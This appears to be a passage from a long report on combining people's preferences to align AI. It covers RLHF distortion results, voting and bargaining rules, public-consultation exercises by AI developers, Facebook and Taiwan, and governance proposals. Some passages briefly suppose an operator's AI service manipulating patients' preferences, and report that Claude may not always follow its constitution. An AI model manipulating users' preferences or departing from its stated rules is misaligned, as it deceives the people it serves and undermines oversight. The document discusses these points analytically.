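Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far training on comparisons can fall short of the best average value. They assume that raters sometimes pick the answer they like less, and do so more often when they see little difference between the two. A number called β measures how reliable the raters are. A rater who values two answers at x and y picks the first with probability

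1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − y))).

The raters' mistakes are useful because they reflect how strongly people prefer one option. In the 51–49 example with β = 5, members of the mild majority choose A only 62 per cent of the time, while members of the intense minority choose B more than 99 per cent of the time. B therefore wins about 68 per cent of all comparisons, although most people slightly prefer A. If β is extremely high, nobody makes mistakes and A wins 51 per cent of comparisons, so the results no longer reflect intensity.

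Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For the Borda count, they proved that distortion never exceeds the square of this expression.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
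| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible figure. It looks for a way of answering that no other would beat on average, rather than giving each answer a score. When preferences form a cycle, as in the three groups above, the result is a lottery that gives each policy a one-third chance.

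In practice, developers also limit how far training can move a model from its earlier version. With this limit, Gölz and colleagues found cases in which the standard method's distortion grows exponentially with β, while Nash learning's stays at the minimum. In these cases, raters mostly compared answers that the model rarely gives. The reward model fit those comparisons well but gave inaccurate scores to the answers the model was likely to give.

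In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied that this mismatch, rather than RLHF itself, causes the exponential loss. The paper's subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers. The researchers study a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B measures the mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the earlier model gives. If there is no mismatch, the standard method performs within a constant factor of the best possible method.

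That is a real defence of the standard method, but it depends on which comparisons the operator collects. It also applies only to the average, which can be high even when a minority does badly. Both papers analyse simplified raters mathematically, and neither measures a loss in a deployed system.

Some of the loss comes from giving everyone the same answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the example of two equally large groups, each of which values its own favourite answer at 1 and the other's at 0. Any single answer, or any lottery over the two, has an average value of one half, while giving each group its favourite achieves 1. The paper also introduces a training method that protects many overlapping groups at once. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08 with this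 method and 1.28 with Nash learning.

The appointments service could use this approach for anything that can differ between patients, such as the tone of its messages or whether it writes or telephones. It could not order the queue as each patient prefers, because moving one patient forward moves another back. Halpern and colleagues add that heavy personalisation may narrow what people learn and reinforce what they already think.

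### What happens when people exaggerate?

All of these results assume that people report their preferences honestly. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that none of the existing methods it examines is strategyproof. Under one of them, a single dishonest rater could, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about something that none of the raters cared about.

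Making a method fully strategyproof can also reduce the average value it achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best average value in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Following one person fails when everyone else wants the opposite, and both fixed options may be worthless to everyone.

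One partial remedy for lying about preferences is to use the median. Suppose five people want a maximum wait of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 weeks. The mean is 8 weeks and the median is 6. If the last person claims to want 100 weeks, the mean jumps to 24 but the median stays at 6. A cautious version of this rule, applied to each feature of a model's behaviour, leaves people little to gain by lying, and it approaches the best result as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. It relies on further assumptions, including that the system can vary each feature independently. A health service often cannot do that, because shorter waits and longer consultations both need more of the same doctors' time.

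Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, identify two simpler rules that are strategyproof and respect unanimous preferences, provided preferences depend linearly on known features. One is to vote separately on each case the system will face. The other is random dictatorship, which picks a participant by lot and follows that person's preferences. Voting case by case gives people nothing to exaggerate, because they report only which way they would decide and not how strongly they feel. But without that information, a mild majority can again outvote an intense minority.

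The risk that participants will report false preferences depends on who they are. One patient among forty million has little reason to do so, but a hospital association that coordinates ten thousand raters has a strong reason, and so does the operator if it recruits the raters itself.

### Adding up preferences when people expect different futures

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding preferences together. He assumed that each person makes consistent choices under risk, by weighing the value of each outcome by its probability, and that whoever decides for the group does the same. He also assumed that if every person is indifferent between two prospects, the group is too. From this he proved that the group's value for any outcome must be a weighted sum of the individuals' values:

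U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

The weights stay the same whatever happens. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how AI researchers have used this theorem to justify combining preferences, and notes that the theorem also requires everyone to hold the same beliefs.

The theorem does not set the weights. Even equal weights are not neutral, because their effect depends on the units. If one patient's values run from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 1, equal weights give the first patient ten times the influence. Somebody has to decide what counts as an equal interest, which is a political decision, like a vote on the queue.

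The requirement of shared beliefs is often not met, because people who want the same things often disagree about what will happen. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a machine should do for two parties with different beliefs. Its plan should be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Under any such plan, the machine uses each party's own beliefs to work out how well an action serves that party. It also changes the parties' weights over time, in proportion to how well each party's beliefs predicted what the machine observed.

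Suppose two regions share the appointments service with equal weights. The north thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of a severe flu season, and the south thinks there is a 30 per cent chance. If severe flu arrives, the service multiplies each weight by the probability that the region gave to it:

- North: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- South: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

These add up to 0.60, so the north's new weight is 0.45 / 0.60 = 75 per cent and the south's is 25 per cent. If the flu season is mild, the relevant forecasts are 10 per cent and 70 per cent, and the new weights are 12.5 per cent for the north and 87.5 per cent for the south.

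Both regions would have reason to sign this agreement, because each expects to get more weight than the other. The north expects an average weight of 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 12.5, or about 69 per cent. The south expects 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 87.5, also about 69 per cent. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) likens the arrangement to settling a bet, and recommends making the bet explicit so that the parties can negotiate better terms. But the benefits depend on both sides keeping to the agreement after one of them has lost the bet.

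The losing side would find that hard to accept. Southern patients need doctors as much as they did before the flu, and most of them had no part in their officials' forecast. A second severe season with the same forecasts would cut the south's weight to 10 per cent, and a third to under 4 per cent. Influence would accumulate with whoever forecasts best, probably the parties with the most data and computing power. If the operator were one of the principals, it could outpredict everyone and end up with nearly all the weight. Companies can accept such terms because they can limit their stake, but a region would be staking its medical care.

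There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that both sides' agreement justifies the bet. The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler described two men who agree to a duel because each is sure he will win. At least one of them is badly mistaken, so their agreement is weak evidence that the duel is good for them. On this view, a shared system should not follow unanimous wishes that rest on contradictory beliefs. The regions could agree to use one public forecast for planning, or set a minimum weight that no forecasting error could reduce. Each would believe it was giving up a better deal, but the loser would have less reason to leave.

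### Comparing the rules

The choice of rule can change the result even when everybody agrees on the facts. Suppose 80 per cent of patients live in cities and 20 per cent in remote districts, and the two groups value three policies as follows.

| Policy | City patients | Remote patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Balance | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Reach | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

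**Maximising the average** selects Speed. This rule counts a gain to one person as much as an equal gain to anyone else, and Harsanyi's theorem gives it some support. But it leaves remote patients with almost nothing because there are many city patients. It also requires values that can be compared between people, and it rewards people who exaggerate.

**Protecting the worst-off** selects Reach, because the lowest value anyone receives is then 0.55. The rule prevents any group from being sacrificed for the comfort of a larger one. However, to raise remote patients from 0.50 to 0.51, it would impose any loss on city patients that did not make them the worst-off. It also gives every group a motive to look worse off than it is. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise the average within limits on the harm to any person or group, and protecting the worst-off is an extreme case of this. In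 the example, a minimum of 0.4 for everyone would select Balance. The minimum is a value judgement, but people can see it and argue about it.

**Bargaining** selects the option that the two groups would agree to if either could walk away. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have without a deal. If both would have nothing without one, the products are 0.09 for Speed, 0.35 for Balance and 0.33 for Reach, so Balance wins. Both groups then have a reason to stay, and the result does not change if one of them measures its values in different units. Its weakness is that people with good alternatives do better. If city patients could get 0.68 from private clinics, their gain would be 0.22 under Speed and only 0.02 under Balance. The products would be 0.022 and 0.010, so Speed would win. A district that had lost its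 own doctors to the national service would have no alternative to fall back on, which would weaken its bargaining position.

**Lotteries** give minorities a chance that majority voting denies them. Under random dictatorship, Speed has an 80 per cent chance of winning and Reach has a 20 per cent chance. Nobody gains by lying, and remote patients can expect 0.20 instead of 0.10. Balance would give them 0.50, but it cannot win because it is nobody's first choice. But under the lottery used in Nash learning, a policy that beats every other by a majority wins for certain, so a permanent majority of 51 per cent would always get its way. People may also refuse to accept that chance decided their medical care, and they would need proof that the operator had not rigged the draw.

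**Proportional rules** give each group of voters a share of the decisions that reflects its size. Suppose the service has £1 million for ten evening clinics that cost £100,000 each. City patients want all ten in cities, and they would win a majority vote. The method of equal shares instead gives each patient control of an equal part of the budget, and the supporters of a project split its cost. If 80% of patients live in cities, they can pay for eight clinics and remote patients can pay for two. The Polish town of Wieliczka and the Swiss town of Aarau both used this method in 2023 to choose local projects. It suits decisions with many parts, such as budgets and opening hours. It doesn't suit decisions that can't be divided, such as a single national definition of an emergency, and it helps a minority less when its members want different things.

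The appointments service could use different rules for different questions. It could use the median to set a maximum wait, use a proportional rule for new clinics, and maximise the average subject to a guaranteed minimum when it ranks patients. The assembly would then have to decide which rule applies to which question, and groups would argue over that choice because they could predict who would win under each rule.

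### What no formula settles

All these rules count people's preferences as given, even about matters that are none of their business. If ten million people would each gain 0.001 from reading a famous patient's medical notes, and she would lose 1, a simple sum favours publication by 10,000 to 1. Most people would say she has a right to privacy and the sum is irrelevant.

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that rights can conflict even with unanimous wishes. In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of a racy novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man controls his own reading, the prude refuses the book and the libertine reads it, yet both would prefer the prude to read it. A rule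 that always follows unanimous preferences must therefore sometimes override people's control over their own lives. A community can protect some rights from any vote, but it has to choose those rights by some means other than the formula that combines people's wishes.

Whoever controls the agenda can control the outcome. In the three-group assembly, a chair who wants "remote districts first" can begin with a vote between the other two policies. "Sickest first" wins that vote and then loses to "remote districts first". Whichever policy enters last wins, so the chair can secure any of the three by holding it back. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when voters disagree about several issues at once, a chair who controls the order of votes can usually lead them to almost any outcome, provided they vote honestly at each step. The operator could have similar power without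 chairing any votes if its engineers draw up the shortlist of workable policies, because even a perfect rule can choose only from that list.

A system that people use every day can also change what they want. Suppose patients value telephone consultations at 0.4 and visits to a doctor at 0.7. The operator could raise the average by paying for more visits. It could also have the service praise telephone consultations until patients value them at 0.8, which would be cheaper. Under all the rules above, the second approach would count as a success. People's wants can also change without any persuasion. The philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for cases in which people stop wanting what they cannot have. For example, patients in a district that lost its clinic ten years ago may no longer ask for one.

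Some patients will have tried telephone consultations and found that they suit them, so going back to people's earlier preferences is not a complete answer. To find out whether preferences have changed, an independent body could repeat the same survey over many years and compare districts that use the service with districts that do not. Whether the new preferences should count depends on how people formed them: whether they heard honest reasons, had other sources of advice, and could still try the alternative.

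## What has happened when the public was given a say?

To apply any rule for combining people's wishes, somebody has to ask people what they want and somebody has to act on the answers. Since 2023, several AI developers have asked the public what it wants. Two older services, a social network and a food charity, went further and gave the people who relied on them a formal role in decisions. Taiwan's government has consulted its citizens online for about a decade. How much say the public had in each case depends on who took part, what they decided, what changed afterwards and who could overrule them.

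### The first experiments with AI models

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The winners tried methods ranging from video discussions to online voting, and some found that participants' views changed from one day to the next. The teams produced prototypes and reports but decided nothing about OpenAI's models. In January 2024 OpenAI set up a small team to continue the research but kept all its power over the models. The Odyssean Institute, a group that promotes deliberation by citizens, calls the grant winners' role purely advisory and compares the programme to market research. It also objects that OpenAI asked how AI systems could improve democracy instead of how to develop its own systems democratically.

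In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on rules that the public had helped to write. Together with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Anthropic thinks this may be one of the first times that members of the public "collectively directed the behavior of a language model".

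The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, then rewrote the remaining ones that had broad support as principles for training. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. The public version put more weight on balanced information and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities.

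Huang, Siddarth and colleagues compared the two resulting models in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including age and disability. The comparison covered one pair of small models and could not show whether people regarded the rules as legitimate.

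The public model remained a research project. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Anthropic had chosen which statements to keep and could have ignored them all. The Odyssean Institute points out that the public constitution shaped only part of the training, so participants had to accept everything else about the model. It also cites vague contributions, such as "AI should be more convenient", as a sign that the organisers had given people too little background.

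Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help people agree. Its Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is a language model that drafts statements for a group. Each member writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and applies a social choice rule to those rankings to pick the best. Members then criticise the chosen statement, and the machine revises it.

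*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of an AI mediator with more than 5,000 participants in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were other participants without professional training, so the trial does not show that the AI is better than a skilled mediator. Participants' views also moved closer together, including in an online assembly of 200 people whom the organisers recruited to resemble the British population.

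The groups agreed on wording, but nobody had promised to act on it, so there was no decision to overrule. The machine also cannot check facts, so a group could agree on a mistake. If the assembly for the appointments service used such a tool, its members would need to know who had trained it, because an operator that supplied the model could steer the compromise by choosing which drafts people saw.

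### A thousand people and OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI first ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which influenced some of the changes it announced in February 2025 in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. It ran a more ambitious exercise that summer. OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August, describes each step from the first question to the revised rules.

OpenAI recruited over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own languages. None of them had to read the Model Spec. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests someone might make to a chatbot, on subjects where people could reasonably disagree. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and gave reasons. They also rated criteria OpenAI had written for a good answer, and wrote their own.

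OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers by the Spec's rules to find out whether people agreed with the Spec. Participants' rankings matched the model's about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret. If it measures how often a participant and the model preferred the same one of two answers, choosing at random would give 50 per cent. OpenAI had also trained the model on data about human preferences, which may have biased its interpretation of the Spec towards what people like. A different model might have applied the same rules differently. Even if agreement were perfect, people might like the company's rules without wanting the company to write them.

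OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In the other, an AI model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed changes and tested which ones brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. The automated method missed something the researcher noticed, which was that participants would want OpenAI's models to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher cannot read everything if millions of people take part. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether participants would have recognised the proposals as their own.

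OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against its safety policy and changes it was already planning. It adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. It had said in advance that it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, which set the most important limits. In Ostrom's terms, participants had the most influence over operational rules and none over how OpenAI makes those rules.

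One of the changes OpenAI adopted clarified its existing rule on political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary that reproduces the wording, the old rule allowed general persuasive content that did not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. The new wording specified that this covered content for a broad audience on any political topic, including a specific politician or party.

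Many participants also wanted the model to tailor political messages to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account, and notes that people who spend little time ranking answers may not fully consider such risks. A participant may not object to one persuasive letter to one voter, but a campaign could send ten million of them. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* now prohibits using its models to create individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one.

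In the third case, OpenAI deferred the proposal. A large share of participants wanted to let consenting adults generate erotica. OpenAI said that this matched its own earlier intentions but that it needed to develop safeguards first. In October 2025 its head, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" planned for early 2026. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (2026) reported that OpenAI put the mode on indefinite hold in March 2026, saying it wanted to concentrate on other products. Some executives and investors had also worried about the mode. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that it still had no release date.

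The public wanted the change and OpenAI had said it did too, but it did not happen when business priorities shifted. OpenAI may have been right to wait, since participants had judged the answers without weighing children's safety. But the participants had no right to an explanation or an appeal.

### What developers have done since

In January 2026, OpenAI returned to the same participants' answers to try to identify the values behind their rankings. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests, and a shorter list of up to four criteria for each request.

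To test the criteria, the researchers used them to score new answers, then asked 982 people to rank those answers, 685 from the original study and 297 new. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better than individual choices. People chose the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, while the scores matched the combined ranking in about three in four comparisons.

Shortening the list also removed some of the disagreement. On a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to leave out religious commentary and another wanted it to include the Islamic context. The shortened list included neither preference. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. They released the data for others to study, but the work gave participants no power over the Model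 Spec.

In March 2026 OpenAI listed public feedback among the reasons it changes its Model Spec, along with problems that staff find, new safety policies and new products. Anthropic relied on a narrower group for its new constitution in January 2026, naming several of its staff and "several Claude models" as authors. Most of the public could comment only after publication. Lawfare left open whether outside examiners would ever have real authority to amend the text.

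Some companies have jointly consulted the public. Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on forums in which people discuss a subject and question experts before giving their views. A 2023 forum on chatbots involved more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that it has grown into an effort by several companies to ask people around the world how to design AI. These forums may give better-informed answers than a quick survey, but the companies still decide what to do with the answers. As of December 2026, no leading developer was known to have bound itself to the result of a public consultation.

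### Facebook's votes and the 30 per cent threshold

In February 2009, Facebook users protested against new terms of service, which they feared would give the company permanent rights over their photographs and messages. Facebook withdrew the terms and offered users a vote on future changes. Under the rules it then adopted, a proposed change would go to a vote if it drew more than 7,000 comments. The result would be binding if more than 30 per cent of active users took part, and advisory otherwise.

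| Vote | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009, on new terms of service | About 666,000 | About 60 million | 74% for the new terms | Adopted them |
| June 2012, on a new data policy | About 343,000 | About 270 million | 87% for the old policy | Adopted the new policy |
| December 2012, on changes that included ending the votes | About 669,000 | About 300 million | 88% for the old rules | Ended the votes |

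Facebook followed only one of the votes, the one in which users agreed with it. In June 2012 turnout was about 0.04 per cent, and it would have had to be nearly 800 times higher for the vote to bind the company. Critics complained that many users never heard about the votes. Facebook argued that the system had encouraged people to post many comments rather than thoughtful ones. Facebook chose the questions, wrote both options and could change the voting system itself after an advisory vote.

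Some turnout threshold was reasonable, because without one a few hundred thousand campaigners could have decided what happened to the data of a billion people. But under the threshold, Facebook treated everyone who didn't vote as if they had left the decision to the company, and an ordinary user had little reason to study a data policy when one vote would make no difference.

A random sample would have avoided much of this problem. If 1,000 randomly chosen people all answer a question, the result will usually be within about three percentage points of what the whole population would have said. Facebook would have learned more about its users' opinions from such a sample than from 343,000 votes by people who had chosen to take part. Members of a small sample also have more reason to study the question, because each vote counts for more.

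With a 30 per cent threshold, the appointments service would need votes from twelve million of its forty million patients on every change to the queue. A ministry that wanted to keep control could promise binding votes on those terms with little risk of losing it.

### The charity whose users designed its algorithm

A smaller project in Pittsburgh gave people a more direct part in decisions. 412 Food Rescue, a charity, collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations that serve people in need. Somebody has to decide where each delivery goes, and the nearest organisation may not be the one whose clients need the food most.

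Lee, Kusbit and colleagues describe in *WeBuildAI* (2019) how donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff designed an algorithm for this choice. Over a series of sessions, a few people from each group compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. A computer used these choices to build a model of each person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and then chose whether the model or the rules represented them better.

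For each delivery, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings with the Borda count. Participants also helped decide how much weight each group should have. They gave the most, nearly half, to the charity's staff, who knew the whole operation, and the next most to the recipients.

The researchers tested the algorithm on past deliveries. It would have sent more food to places with high poverty and poor access to food, without making volunteers drive further. Participants learned how such algorithms work, and staff discovered that their own decisions had been inconsistent. These results come from one service and a simulation, so they do not show whether the arrangement would last over years of use.

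The charity kept control of the final decisions. The algorithm was meant to give the charity's dispatcher a ranked list of recipients to choose from, and the charity could stop using the algorithm. But participants had both shaped the rule for making decisions and commented on its results, which is more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's participants did.

Much of this success may have depended on conditions that a national health service would lack. Everyone involved wanted the food to reach people who needed it, the groups were small, and a mistake usually meant a poorer match rather than a death. Forty million patients could not all attend a series of sessions, and if they chose representatives to build the models, they would have to trust those representatives.

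### Taiwan's record of turning input into law

In 2014 students in Taiwan occupied the parliament for more than three weeks to protest a trade agreement with China. A minister then asked a community of volunteer programmers to create a better way for citizens to discuss laws. The result was vTaiwan, a process that combines online discussion with meetings between officials, companies and citizens.

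vTaiwan used Polis, as Anthropic later did. Participants cannot reply to one another on the site, which makes it harder to start a quarrel. The software sorts people into groups with similar views and highlights statements that several groups support. In 2015 vTaiwan took up the dispute between taxi drivers and Uber, the ride-booking company. People on different sides agreed that drivers should have insurance and that Uber should meet the same basic obligations as others. The government used these points when it wrote new rules in 2016.

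By 2018 vTaiwan participants had discussed 26 issues, and the organisers reported that about 80 per cent had led to some government action. That is a far better record than any AI developer has shown, but the organisers counted many kinds of action as a success. The government also helped to choose the issues, so it may have favoured those on which it already wanted to act. The government was never obliged to follow the results, and officials used the process much less after 2018.

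Taiwan has also consulted its citizens about AI. In 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen telephone numbers to ask what to do about online scams, including advertisements that used AI to imitate famous people. About 450 people then discussed the problem online in groups of ten. That July the parliament passed a law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements and makes them liable for some losses if they don't. The parliament could have rejected the citizens' input, but once that input became law, the companies had to comply.

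Rose cites a claim by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, that public trust rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 after these and other reforms. The reforms may have helped, but 2014 was a year of political crisis, and in 2020 many Taiwanese approved of their government's response to the pandemic. A new president had also taken office in between.

### Can input lead to control?

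Almost all of these consultations left the final decision with the body that organised them. Most would score L1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, meaning that the public advises on questions the controller has chosen. Lazar and Pascal (2023) argue in *AGI and Democracy* that this limit is built into such exercises, writing that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control".

Participants in OpenAI's exercise could say how a chatbot should answer a request about a politician, but OpenAI did not ask them which data to use, how quickly to release new models or whether to build AGI at all. Lazar and Pascal think the public should first decide whether to build AGI. They also expect investors to prevail when the public interest conflicts with profit. A company that has raised tens of billions of dollars may accept the public's view on tone or balance, which costs it little, but resist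 the public's view on anything that would delay a product.

Supporters of consultation can reply that a society has to learn how to consult the public before it can safely make the results binding. Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI found that its automated method missed concerns that a human reader noticed, and that opinions about single answers do not translate neatly into general rules. Anthropic's exercise produced statements too vague to guide a model. If either process had been binding from the start, the rules would have included these mistakes. The WeBuildAI participants understood the algorithm better by the end, so they would probably have used binding power better then than at the beginning.

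We learn less from consultation about what happens when power is at stake, because organised groups have little reason to exaggerate until the result is binding. Nobody learns from these exercises how to enforce a decision that the operator dislikes. Most of the experience also stays with the company, which learns how to ask questions and interpret the answers, while the participants' involvement ends with the exercise.

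These cases also give little reason to expect that public input will grow into control by itself. Facebook at first held votes that could in principle bind it, but later stopped holding them. Anthropic asked 1,000 members of the public to help write a constitution in 2023 and consulted roughly a dozen outside reviewers in 2026. Taiwan's consultations had more effect because the government had the power to pass laws and was willing to act on the results, but they also became less common when officials lost interest.

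The Odyssean Institute wants participants to have enforceable authority from the start. It also quotes the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who doubts that more participation is the answer. He considers it costly and would rather make existing governments and administrations more democratic. His alternative would spare patients from attending repeated public consultations, but it relies on elections and officials that a centralised AI system might weaken.

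A controller could show that consultation was having an effect by giving up a little power at a time. The ministry could first promise to publish its reasons whenever it rejected an assembly's proposal. It could then let the assembly make binding decisions about small matters, such as the wording of messages, and extend this to the order of the queue if the early decisions worked well. Setting the timetable in law would make it harder for the ministry to stop halfway.

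### A council of 100 citizens

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a way to give public decisions force without ordering companies to obey them. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three AI constitutions, and a developer would have to adopt one of them to sell a model to the federal government.

Members would serve for two years, after a three-month course on AI. Developers, universities and non-profit organisations could submit constitutions for them to choose from, as could members of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the American government, would check the submissions for gaps and dangers and evaluate models trained on them, but it would not choose among the constitutions. The three chosen constitutions would stay in force for two years. If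 AI advanced so fast that one became inadequate, CAISI could call the council together and suggest amendments.

Developers could ignore the council only by giving up federal contracts, which Frazier expects few to do. Frazier also thinks that large companies and other customers might come to demand the same standard. Rose sees such a council as a possible step from public input towards public oversight. In all of the developers' consultations so far, a company could set aside a choice it disliked and keep selling to the government.

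Frazier accepts that the plan may have fatal flaws. One is that the council would select constitutions but not write them. If every strong candidate came from a developer, the council could end up giving public approval to rules that the companies had written for themselves. A developer could also pick whichever of the three constitutions required the fewest changes. Collecting 100,000 signatures offers a way to bypass the companies, but a well-funded campaign group could do this much more easily than a group of patients.

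Control over information poses a similar problem. Experts from government and industry would put together the training course, and CAISI would vet it, so the people the council was meant to check would shape what its members knew. An administration that disliked the council's likely choice could influence the council through CAISI or change the purchasing rules. The council would be safer from such pressure if it could hire its own experts and its members could call meetings themselves.

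A council of a hundred people is also too small to guarantee that every group has a member. In a simple random draw, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population has about a 37 per cent chance of having no member on the council (0.99¹⁰⁰). Organisers can set quotas for age, region or income, but they have to decide which groups matter. Many people they invite would refuse a two-year commitment, and those who accepted might be unusually interested in politics or have more free time than most. People in other countries would have no seat, although many of them use the same models.

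A constitution also affects people only as far as the model follows it. Frazier considers these documents very effective. But Neerav Kingsland, of the Anthropic Institute, told a Harvard audience in September 2026 that he could not promise Claude would follow its constitution every time, according to the Harvard Gazette. The council would therefore need regular tests of the models on sale and the power to suspend a contract when a model failed.

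For a centralised AI system, the plan's greatest weakness is that it depends on the government being able to buy elsewhere. The government can credibly threaten to do that while several companies compete for contracts. If one system ran the hospitals, the tax office and the army, the government could hardly cancel the contract because the operator had rejected the council's constitution. If the government ran the system itself, it would have to enforce the rule against itself.

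The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI developers and national governments. It could consider the interests of people whom an American council would leave out. But it would have no federal contracts to offer or withhold, so it would need another way to make developers comply.

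## Can a company be made to answer to the public?

Frazier's council would put pressure on AI developers from outside, through the government's purchases. The public could also seek power inside the company that runs the system. Suppose a private company runs the national appointments service. If the people who elect its directors had to answer to patients, the directors would have a reason to listen to patients too, and so would the managers, because the directors choose the chief executive.

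### Who can dismiss whom

| | Who elects and removes the directors | Who can enforce a public purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | Nobody, since the company need not have one |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Large shareholders, in court |
| Company controlled by a foundation | The foundation's board | The foundation's board, and officials who supervise charities |
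| Company with a trust | Trustees for some seats, shareholders for the rest | The trustees, through the directors they choose |

In an ordinary company, shareholders usually have one vote per share, and the directors they elect can dismiss the chief executive. Some companies give their founders shares with extra votes, which can let them win board elections while owning only a small part of the business.

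A public benefit corporation has the same chain of command, but its directors have a wider duty. In Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, they must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Only shareholders can sue them for neglecting this duty, so a patient stuck in an unfair queue could cite the operator's public purpose but not enforce it. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

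A foundation has no shareholders, and its directors usually choose their own successors. In the United States, a state's attorney general can take a charity to court if it abandons its purpose. A trust may control only part of a company's board, so its power depends on how many seats it fills. Trustees who fill three of seven seats can only object to the board's decisions, but trustees who fill four can replace their directors until they find four willing to dismiss the chief executive.

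### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

OpenAI's business was controlled by a nonprofit board with a clear legal right to dismiss Sam Altman. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Nearly all of the company's 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026).

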